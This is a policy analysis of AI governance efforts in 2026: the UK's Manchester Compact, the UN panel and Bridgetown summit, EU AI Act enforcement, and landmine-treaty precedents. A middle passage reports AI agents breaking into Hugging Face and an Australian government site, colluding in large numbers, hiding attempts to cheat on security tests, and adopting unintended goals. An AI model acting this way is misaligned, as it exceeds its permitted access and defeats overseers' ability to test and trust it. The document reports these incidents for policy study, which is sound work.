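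Britain then began to cooperate more closely with several of these countries. In October it renewed a partnership with Canada. The two governments will develop compatible security standards, share information and consider staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. On 9 November Burnham joined Macron's call, where he offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and discussed the G20, according to the official summary, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). The summary does not mention a signature, but Britain was on the Dutch list the next day.

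This was a change from the Paris summit of February 2025, when Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. The new declaration covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so it meets at least part of that objection. It was also easier for a close American ally to sign than the September Call, because it does not demand mandatory testing before every release, plan an international institution or affect Britain's existing agreements with developers.

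### The proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham became more insistent at the end of November. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which systems might improve themselves without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that he wants G20 countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact":

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
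2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first three largely overlap with the Paris Call. The main difference is that the third does not let developers decide when independent checks are appropriate. A compact that kept this wording would go further than the Paris Call, though negotiators often add this kind of discretion later.

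Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The standards could matter more than the compact's general principles, because governments can adopt them in national law without waiting for the G20, and the Paris signatories promised strict compliance with standards that national authorities recognise. The government's latest budget provides another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

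The G20 gives Burnham a forum that includes both the United States and China, which the Norwegian, Finnish and French initiatives lacked. However, it normally works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken a compact. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of reporting by Politico, quotes a senior figure familiar with the government's discussions who favoured something close to a "coalition of the willing". Under that model, willing countries could move first while Britain kept the talks open to the others. But if the United States and China stayed out, the compact would have the same gap in membership as the Paris Call.

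The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and Burnham has said that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Politico's sources nevertheless expected him to begin private talks rather than make any major move when he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami. Few people in the government knew what form the compact would take.

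## The United Nations track and the Bridgetown summit

All 193 member states can take part in the United Nations' work on AI. They include China, which was absent from the launches of both the Norwegian and Finnish Call and the Paris Call, and many countries that had little part in the earlier summits. The work takes place mainly in a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and occasionally in the Security Council. None of the three currently regulates AI. In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown, where the secretary-general gave governments a year to write a common framework for managing AI risks.

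### The scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military, and they are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, is one of its two co-chairs.

The United States and China both accepted the founding resolution, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. But in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, China voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can work without American support, but it cannot make American companies give it information.

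In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel warned that nobody had reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The panel's first brief on a single subject, published on 21 September, the day of the Norwegian and Finnish Call, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software tool not designed for communication between them. The agents hid attempts to cheat in security tests, and some "sacrificed" themselves for the benefit of the group.

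Bengio described three conditions that could lead to loss of control of an AI system: it has a goal its developers did not intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. He said all three were present in this case. The immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the experts were more worried that current training methods could lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they were doing. If so, securing test environments better would address only part of the problem. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty as reassurance, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

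The brief gave every government the same independent account of the incident within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure. The panel could move this quickly partly because its members are scientists and other experts who do not have to negotiate their findings with 193 governments.

### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. At its launch in September 2025, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that every country would have a seat at the table for the first time. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, he said he wanted the Dialogue to promote safe systems, compatible national rules and open innovation.

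The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. This figure looks a little high, since the UN has 193 members and 86 countries had joined the New Delhi Declaration in February, which would leave 107. Some of those 86 may have signed without taking part in any talks. Even so, the Dialogue reached many governments that other AI meetings had missed.

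The United States and China both accepted the resolution that created the Dialogue, but they want different things from such talks. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue "in this forum and in others" must not drift towards global governance. He preferred that countries share good practices and build their own expertise. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and invited other countries to join a Chinese initiative on global AI governance.

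### The Security Council meeting

They were speaking at a ministerial meeting on 23 September, which France had called as that month's president of the Council. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this was its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*, a European diplomat also warned that algorithms reacting to one another might start a war.

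On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics site in June and read non-public files.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported specific proposals from several of the invited speakers. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring model capabilities and for secure channels to warn governments about new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to assess frontier models and verify one another's claims.

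Kratsios echoed President Trump in rejecting new global governance structures. Fu attacked the pursuit of "digital hegemony" by "certain major Powers", apparently meaning the United States. He wanted technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight, but he also promoted open-source development, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus, as reported by 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The meeting ended without an agreement, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

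The Council is nevertheless the only UN body that could act both quickly and with legal force. It has only fifteen members, and its decisions can bind every UN member state. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A resolution along the lines of Amodei's first proposal could extend those duties to AI models that help people make such weapons. But because of the veto, the Council can pass only measures that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can all accept.

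### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Estimates of attendance range from about 150 to more than 250 people, some of whom joined online. UN officials expected ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes and people from the industry. The United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state, and Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages. The scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the summit.

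The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). This representation was modest compared with the Bletchley Park summit, which the American vice-president attended. The agenda excluded military uses of AI, and the organisers had not planned to negotiate a text.

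The summit produced no binding commitments. The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, a political appeal that urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the developing world. It contained no firm financial pledges. It was unclear which governments would formally support it, and there was no evidence of a commitment from the United States or China, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

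Guterres's most important request was for a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him asking member states to "develop" it within the next year. But allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that the call was for states to "begin discussions". The second request is much easier to satisfy, and a government could cite it if it had no results after a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the timetable.

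The framework would cover safety measures, testing, standards, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with help for countries that could not apply it alone. Countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. In his opening speech, Guterres said no single model would suit everyone and asked for common terms and comparable assessments, as reported in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

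One year might be enough for a framework of this kind. Governments could agree on what counts as a serious incident or a near miss, and on what a report should contain, without deciding when a developer must stop. Oversight is harder because someone would need access to the models, and the United States, which could help provide it, opposes new global structures.

### The fund and the shared computing pools

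The main financial proposal was a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. Guterres had asked for this sum in New Delhi in February, saying it was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). Nine months later, the Bridgetown text still named no donors.

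Three billion dollars would do little to help poorer countries build frontier models, since it is about 0.4% of what five American companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. But testing is much cheaper. The same sum would pay for Britain's AI Security Institute for about 34 years at its reported annual budget, or for several regional institutes for a decade. The fund is also meant to pay for skills, data and computing power for general use, so how its managers divided the money would matter as much as the total.

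Summit participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly provide a basic level of computing power. Sharing makes sense because a small country might need many chips for a few weeks of testing and very few for the rest of the year. With a shared pool and trained staff, Caribbean countries could test open-weight models in their own languages, but they would still need the developer's permission to test closed models.

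A model that passes safety tests in London or San Francisco is not necessarily safe in Bridgetown, so local tests could find problems that other testers miss. In a brief published the day before the summit, the scientific panel stressed that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. The joint tests by AI safety institutes had similar results.

### What states without frontier developers want

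The smaller states argue that they bear risks from systems they neither build nor have the means to test. An AI agent can attack a bank in any country with an internet connection, but high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited. Mottley added that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them.

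When asked whether a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, she said yes. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and argued that this should be a condition of sale.

Liability would give developers a financial reason to prevent harm in countries where they have few customers. It would also help a victim that had never bought anything from the developer, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. But the bank would have to prove whose agent had attacked it, and the developer would hold much of the evidence. If the developer had no assets in Barbados, the bank would probably also need an American court to enforce a Barbadian judgment. An international framework could help by requiring developers to keep records and getting states to recognise one another's judgments.

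If a model used by Barbadian hospitals or banks began to behave dangerously, the government could use the switch to have it disconnected without waiting for the developer or Washington. The switch would not stop an agent attacking from abroad. The hospitals and banks would also need a way to work without the model, or the government would be reluctant to use the switch.

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could refuse these terms and lose very little revenue. The terms would be harder to refuse if many countries put the same clause in their contracts or laws. This gives small states a practical reason to prefer a universal framework, besides their wish to be heard. In his message to the summit, Macron likewise argued for tying market access to the Paris Call.

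### Universal membership or small groups

The strongest practical argument for working through the UN is that dangerous models will not come only from countries that join a Western coalition. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Chinese models have users worldwide, so a system of tests or incident reports that left them out would have a large gap. China also says it prefers to work through universal bodies.

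Those who reject small groups also consider them unfair. Fu described them as "us-versus-them" cliques and warned that they would lead to incompatible technical standards. Guterres argued that a few powerful actors should not monopolise the governance of AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. He believes the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. Critics said the Bletchley and Seoul summits left too many people out, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. Even at Bletchley, the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said that a discussion among only Euro-Atlantic countries and China would miss "potentially huge amounts of stuff".

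Supporters of small groups value their candour and speed. On the second day at Bletchley, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held a session without China for leaders "with shared values". He wanted them to discuss their hopes and worries in private, according to Star Tribune's *UK's Sunak discusses AI risks with Kamala Harris at summit*. Trust matters especially in testing, since a government will not readily show a rival how to get a model to write an attack. Comparing code and transcripts, as the institutes did in their joint tests, would also be very difficult with 193 participants.

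UN negotiations can be slow. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended those talks to 2028. If every state has to agree, as Russia wants, the most reluctant government can delay the others or weaken the text. The General Assembly can avoid this by voting, as it did on the panel's members, but a vote over US objections does not give anyone access to American laboratories.

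A smaller membership does not guarantee stricter rules either. A few weeks before the Security Council meeting, the G20 countries unanimously endorsed a non-binding American text called the Carolina Principles. It advises governments to regulate AI sector by sector and to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. China and Russia supported it, and so did Australia, Canada and Germany, which then signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call proposing to explore a new international institution. The United States and China can evidently agree in a group of this size, though here they agreed on light regulation.

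Governments can use more than one route. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call, and Gill presented this as momentum for the UN's work rather than competition with it. A small group with experienced testers could write a procedure for evaluating models or reporting incidents, and the UN could then help other countries adopt it. This would satisfy Mottley's complaint only if countries such as Barbados had a chance to change the procedure before it was final.

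## The European Union's AI Act as a condition of market access

The European Union, which has about 450 million people, set terms for selling AI in its market in its AI Act of 2024. A country as small as Barbados could not make a frontier developer accept such terms. The Act is the best test so far of whether governments can regulate American and Chinese developers by setting conditions on access to a market the developers want.

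### How the Act reaches foreign developers

The Act applies to a foreign company when it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. Selling access over the internet counts, and under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public site from which Europeans can download it also counts. Foreign developers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU whom the regulator can contact.

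All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, which Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. An open licence exempts some smaller models from part of the paperwork, but not models with systemic risk.

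A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations in training, or after the developer learns that it will. A developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before training starts, but it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is unusually capable.

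Under these rules, a developer evaluates its own model and can release it without a licence or other prior approval. The Commission may then check the developer's work. The Norwegian and Finnish Call was stricter because it would have made independent evaluation mandatory before deployment.

### The Code of Practice

The duties in the Act are broad, so the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how a company can meet them. Independent experts wrote it after consulting developers and others. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

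Much of the safety chapter resembles the Seoul commitments, but the Code specifies four risks that every company must examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company sends the regulator a report on each model. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

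The Code is more precise about incident reporting than any of the declarations of autumn 2026. A company has two days to make a first report if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies choose their own risk limits, as they do under the Seoul commitments, but under the Code a regulator with legal powers can challenge those limits.

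The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, published in August 2025, and none is known to have signed since.

### Enforcement in late 2026

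The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order corrections and have a model removed from the market, as Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

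The EU has delayed parts of its AI Act, but the duties on general-purpose models and the Commission's power to fine their developers began on schedule (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The delay mainly affects "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for these systems. Most now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys apply from August 2028.

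The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents some of the developers. According to Mondaq, the office sent two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office.

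In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law. By early December there was no public sign of a fine or an order to withdraw a frontier model. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts.

The summer's break-ins had already shown how much the EU depended on what companies chose to disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Those powers were still days from taking effect when OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the office's response would be a better test if a company failed to inform the EU of a similar attack now.

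Anton Leicht, who thinks middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier development, doubts that the EU will pass such a test. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that technology rules with effects abroad worked only while few people paid attention to them. He also cites repeated delays to the Act, but these are weaker evidence because the frontier rules stayed on schedule. His political argument is harder to answer until the Commission imposes a large fine and keeps it in place.

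### Chinese developers and the Act

Arab48 reports that Chinese companies received some of the August requests, but the Commission has not named them or said how they replied. If they were in the group of more than 30, they had not published the training data summaries the Act requires. No Chinese developer is publicly known to comply fully.

An earlier dispute under privacy law suggests that the AI Act could be difficult to enforce. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the open-weight model and run it themselves.

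### Proposals for a joint market

Several countries could apply the EU's method together by admitting to their markets only models that pass tests they have agreed on. According to dpa-AFX, Macron's proposal at the Bridgetown summit would require companies only to agree with the principles of the Paris Call, which they could do without passing any test.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr made a more demanding proposal in an October essay, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets depend on pre-deployment testing and independent audits, and could share laboratories and an incident-reporting system. A Bloomberg column that Mint published in February had proposed a similar exchange that included access to schools, hospitals, courts and power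 grids. Public procurement is a useful place to start because a government can change what it buys more quickly than it can pass a law for the whole economy.

Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, would apply the condition to countries instead of individual models. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December 2026, he proposes a standards body like the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. The G7 created the task force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The task force judges whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough, but does not send inspectors to banks. Its members apply extra checks to dealings with countries that fail. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

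In Trager's version, members could refuse AI products from countries that regulate AI badly. The body could check much of a country's regulation by reading its published laws, without sending inspectors to California. However, a country might have a good law that it rarely enforces, and a careful developer could lose its customers because of its government's failings. Testing each model avoids that unfairness but needs far more staff and much better access.

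### When a developer would comply

Suppose a developer earns R a year, with a share s of that coming from sales in the coalition. It can meet the rule everywhere, make a separate version for the coalition, or leave that market. Leaving would cost it sR a year in lost sales, so it will comply only if one of the other two options costs less.

OpenAI is a convenient example. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. The other figures here are assumptions:

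- Testing and extra safeguards cost $0.2 billion a year, more than twice the reported annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.
- A separate version costs another $1 billion a year to build and maintain.
- The company releases one major model a year, which raises its sales by a fifth. A month's delay worldwide therefore costs about $0.83 billion. If only the coalition has to wait, the cost is s times that amount.

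For a delay of d months, complying everywhere costs 0.2 + 0.83d billion dollars, making a separate version for the EU costs 1.2 + 0.83ds billion, and leaving the EU market costs 50s billion.

| Coalition's share of sales | Sales lost by leaving | Cheapest choice with a 1-month delay | With a 3-month delay | With a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.0bn | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| 5% | $2.5bn | Comply everywhere, $1.03bn | Separate version, $1.33bn | Separate version, $1.45bn |
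| 15% | $7.5bn | Comply everywhere, $1.03bn | Separate version, $1.58bn | Separate version, $1.95bn |
| 30% | $15bn | Comply everywhere, $1.03bn | Separate version, $1.95bn | Separate version, $2.70bn |

A coalition that accounts for 3% of the company's sales could keep it in the coalition's market. By leaving, the company would lose less than the value of those sales, because it would no longer pay for the computing power that serves those customers. But even if computing for customers cost half of all revenue, a coalition with 5 or 6% of sales would be enough.

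Making the company change its behaviour in the rest of the world is harder. Once testing delays a release by more than roughly five to eight weeks, depending on the coalition's share, making a separate version for the coalition becomes cheaper than delaying the release everywhere. The coalition then gets a tested model, but criminals abroad can use the untested version released elsewhere to attack it. Fast tests would therefore do more for safety than a slightly larger coalition. They would add little delay if they ran during the 30 days in which the White House has asked to review new models, and if developers could share the models with foreign testers by then.

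Whether EU rules spread beyond Europe depends on whether companies can practically maintain a separate version for Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. In the first, a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full European documentation only to Europeans, so the rules will not spread as the EU's privacy rules did. The privacy rules made companies rebuild their data systems, and few wanted to run two. In the second, the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, which is expensive to customise, so signatories will follow them worldwide.

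Each view is right about some of the rules. A company can easily make a chatbot refuse more requests in Europe than in Brazil, but it can't protect a model's parameters from theft in only one market. If a company can't make a separate version, the coalition must account for about 2% of the company's sales to make a one-month delay worth accepting, 5% for three months and 10% for six.

How much a company loses by delaying a model also depends on its competitors. If it waits alone, it may lose customers to a rival with a newer model, but it loses fewer if its rivals have to wait too. Chinese developers might not gain much from an American delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that they learn from American releases, so if American companies waited six months, they would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

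The company's fourth choice is to break the rule and pay the fine. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion here, slightly less than the cost of a separate version when the share is 15% and the delay is three months. A coalition that could only impose fines would have no more leverage than one with 3% of the company's sales, so the Commission's power to remove a model from the market is essential.

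### Internal models and open-weight downloads

A coalition cannot penalize a company by denying market access to a model the company never sells, yet an unreleased model can still do harm, as the summer's incidents showed. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments had gone wrong.

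The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. These two positions are compatible for a model that the company eventually sells, because the regulator can then ask how the company developed it. A model that never leaves a laboratory in San Francisco is much harder to regulate. A coalition could require a company to handle all its models safely as a condition of selling any of them, though the US government would probably object strongly to foreign rules for research in the United States.

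The law applies to open-weight models, but a developer with no staff or property in Europe can ignore a fine, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Regulators can still press the companies that distribute software. On 2 December 2026 the EU began banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Similar pressure on app stores and cloud providers would keep a banned model out of most ordinary businesses, but it would not stop a capable attacker, who needs only one copy.

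### Products that companies have withheld

If a company leaves, the coalition's own members lose its products. Companies have withheld several from Europe, though not so far because of the AI Act's duties on systemic risk:

- In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025.
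- In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models that could process images in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it published them that September, the licence excluded companies and individuals based there.
- Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training and a check on users' ages.

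The Italian case fits the worked example best. OpenAI made the changes because they cost little compared with losing a large country's market. Meta's decision shows that a company may leave part of a market when it earns little there directly, as Meta did because it gave those models away. None of these cases involved a demand to delay a company's best model by months.

Europeans could also lose access to American models for reasons unrelated to their own rules, as they did for eighteen days in June 2026. That month, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). If Washington decides who counts as a trusted partner, it can reward governments that leave American companies alone. In December, Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China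 had restricted access to leading technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous (HotNews.ro, *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*). European alternatives would make it easier to refuse an unsafe foreign model, but they will take years to build.

### American pressure on EU rules

The Trump administration has opposed European technology rules since it took office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry (Free Malaysia Today, *Macron tells AI summit he’s determined to ‘shape rules’ with allies*, 2026). In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to limit exports of American technology and chips to them. That December his trade representative threatened fees or restrictions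 on European service companies and listed Mistral among the possible targets.

These threats mostly concerned digital taxes and the EU's rules for online platforms, but they would work just as well against a fine under the AI Act. They change the calculation in the worked example, where a developer compares the cost of compliance with its lost sales, because a government has to weigh the benefit of safer models against possible damage to its carmakers and farmers. The EU negotiates trade as one bloc, which protects its smaller members. Washington could offer separate deals to each member of a looser coalition of India, Japan and Brazil, which would have no such protection unless its members agreed in advance to respond together.

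It is hard to tell how much American pressure has achieved. Macron and Virkkunen were already promising simpler rules at the Paris summit, and Macron spoke of the need to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", according to Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*. European companies also wanted lighter rules. The EU later delayed the high-risk rules, officially because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. If American pressure contributed, it did not remove the duties that matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic.

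The EU could more easily defend itself against a charge of discrimination if its demands resembled those in American law. California already regulates frontier developers, so some of the duties are familiar to them. But research cited by Schwab and colleagues found that California's law and the AI Act define reportable harms differently, so a company cannot assume that one incident report will satisfy both.

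## Treaties concluded without the great powers

The EU can threaten to shut a developer out of its market. Other groups of states have tried to influence powerful countries outside the group without such a threat, by banning a weapon among themselves and hoping its use would become disreputable everywhere. They agreed bans on landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017, and the United States, Russia and China joined none of them. The landmine ban has the longest record and the best evidence of influence on non-members, although five members have recently left.

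### The Ottawa process

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on them or comes close, and they can kill for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s governments discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 1996 they agreed on restrictions. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any military power could block a ban.

Six non-governmental organisations had been campaigning for a ban on landmines since 1992. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched separate negotiations for willing governments, and 122 countries signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. It came into force in March 1999. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (2026) credits the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that grew out of those six groups, with driving the process.

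Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must also destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help victims. No inspectorate checks their compliance, so members report on themselves, and the campaign publishes its own findings every year in the *Landmine Monitor*.

Negotiating without the great powers made the landmine ban stricter as well as quicker to conclude. The United States said it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula, and a treaty that required American consent would probably have exempted Korea.

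### How non-members behaved

The Mine Ban Treaty has largely worked among its members. Ninety-four countries have destroyed all their stockpiled mines, more than 55 million in total, and 157 of the 162 current members report having no stockpile, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

For years, the United States acted almost as if it had joined the Mine Ban Treaty. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), it made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money for mine clearance than any other country. Several other non-members have limited their trade in mines. The official positions listed in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025) include export moratoria by India, Israel, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and a Chinese moratorium on importing mines that do not meet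 the 1996 restrictions.

The treaty explains only part of this restraint. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, Israel in 1994 and South Korea in 1995, all before Axworthy invited governments to Ottawa. The same public pressure probably led to both the moratoria and the treaty. The treaty may then have helped keep the moratoria in place, partly because an exporter loses few sales when most potential customers have promised not to buy.

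Countries that thought they needed mines kept them. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine, and in Myanmar both the army and its opponents use them. Fifteen countries outside the treaty make anti-personnel mines or keep the option of making them. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest figure since 2020. Egypt, which is also outside the treaty, has complained that the treaty's weaknesses kept out the largest producers, and has argued that governments should negotiate disarmament agreements within the United Nations.

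American restraint also proved easy to reverse because the United States had not joined the mine ban treaty. The Biden administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine in late 2024, which Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* condemned for undermining the global stigma against the weapon. In a December 2025 memo, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American forces use mines anywhere in the world.

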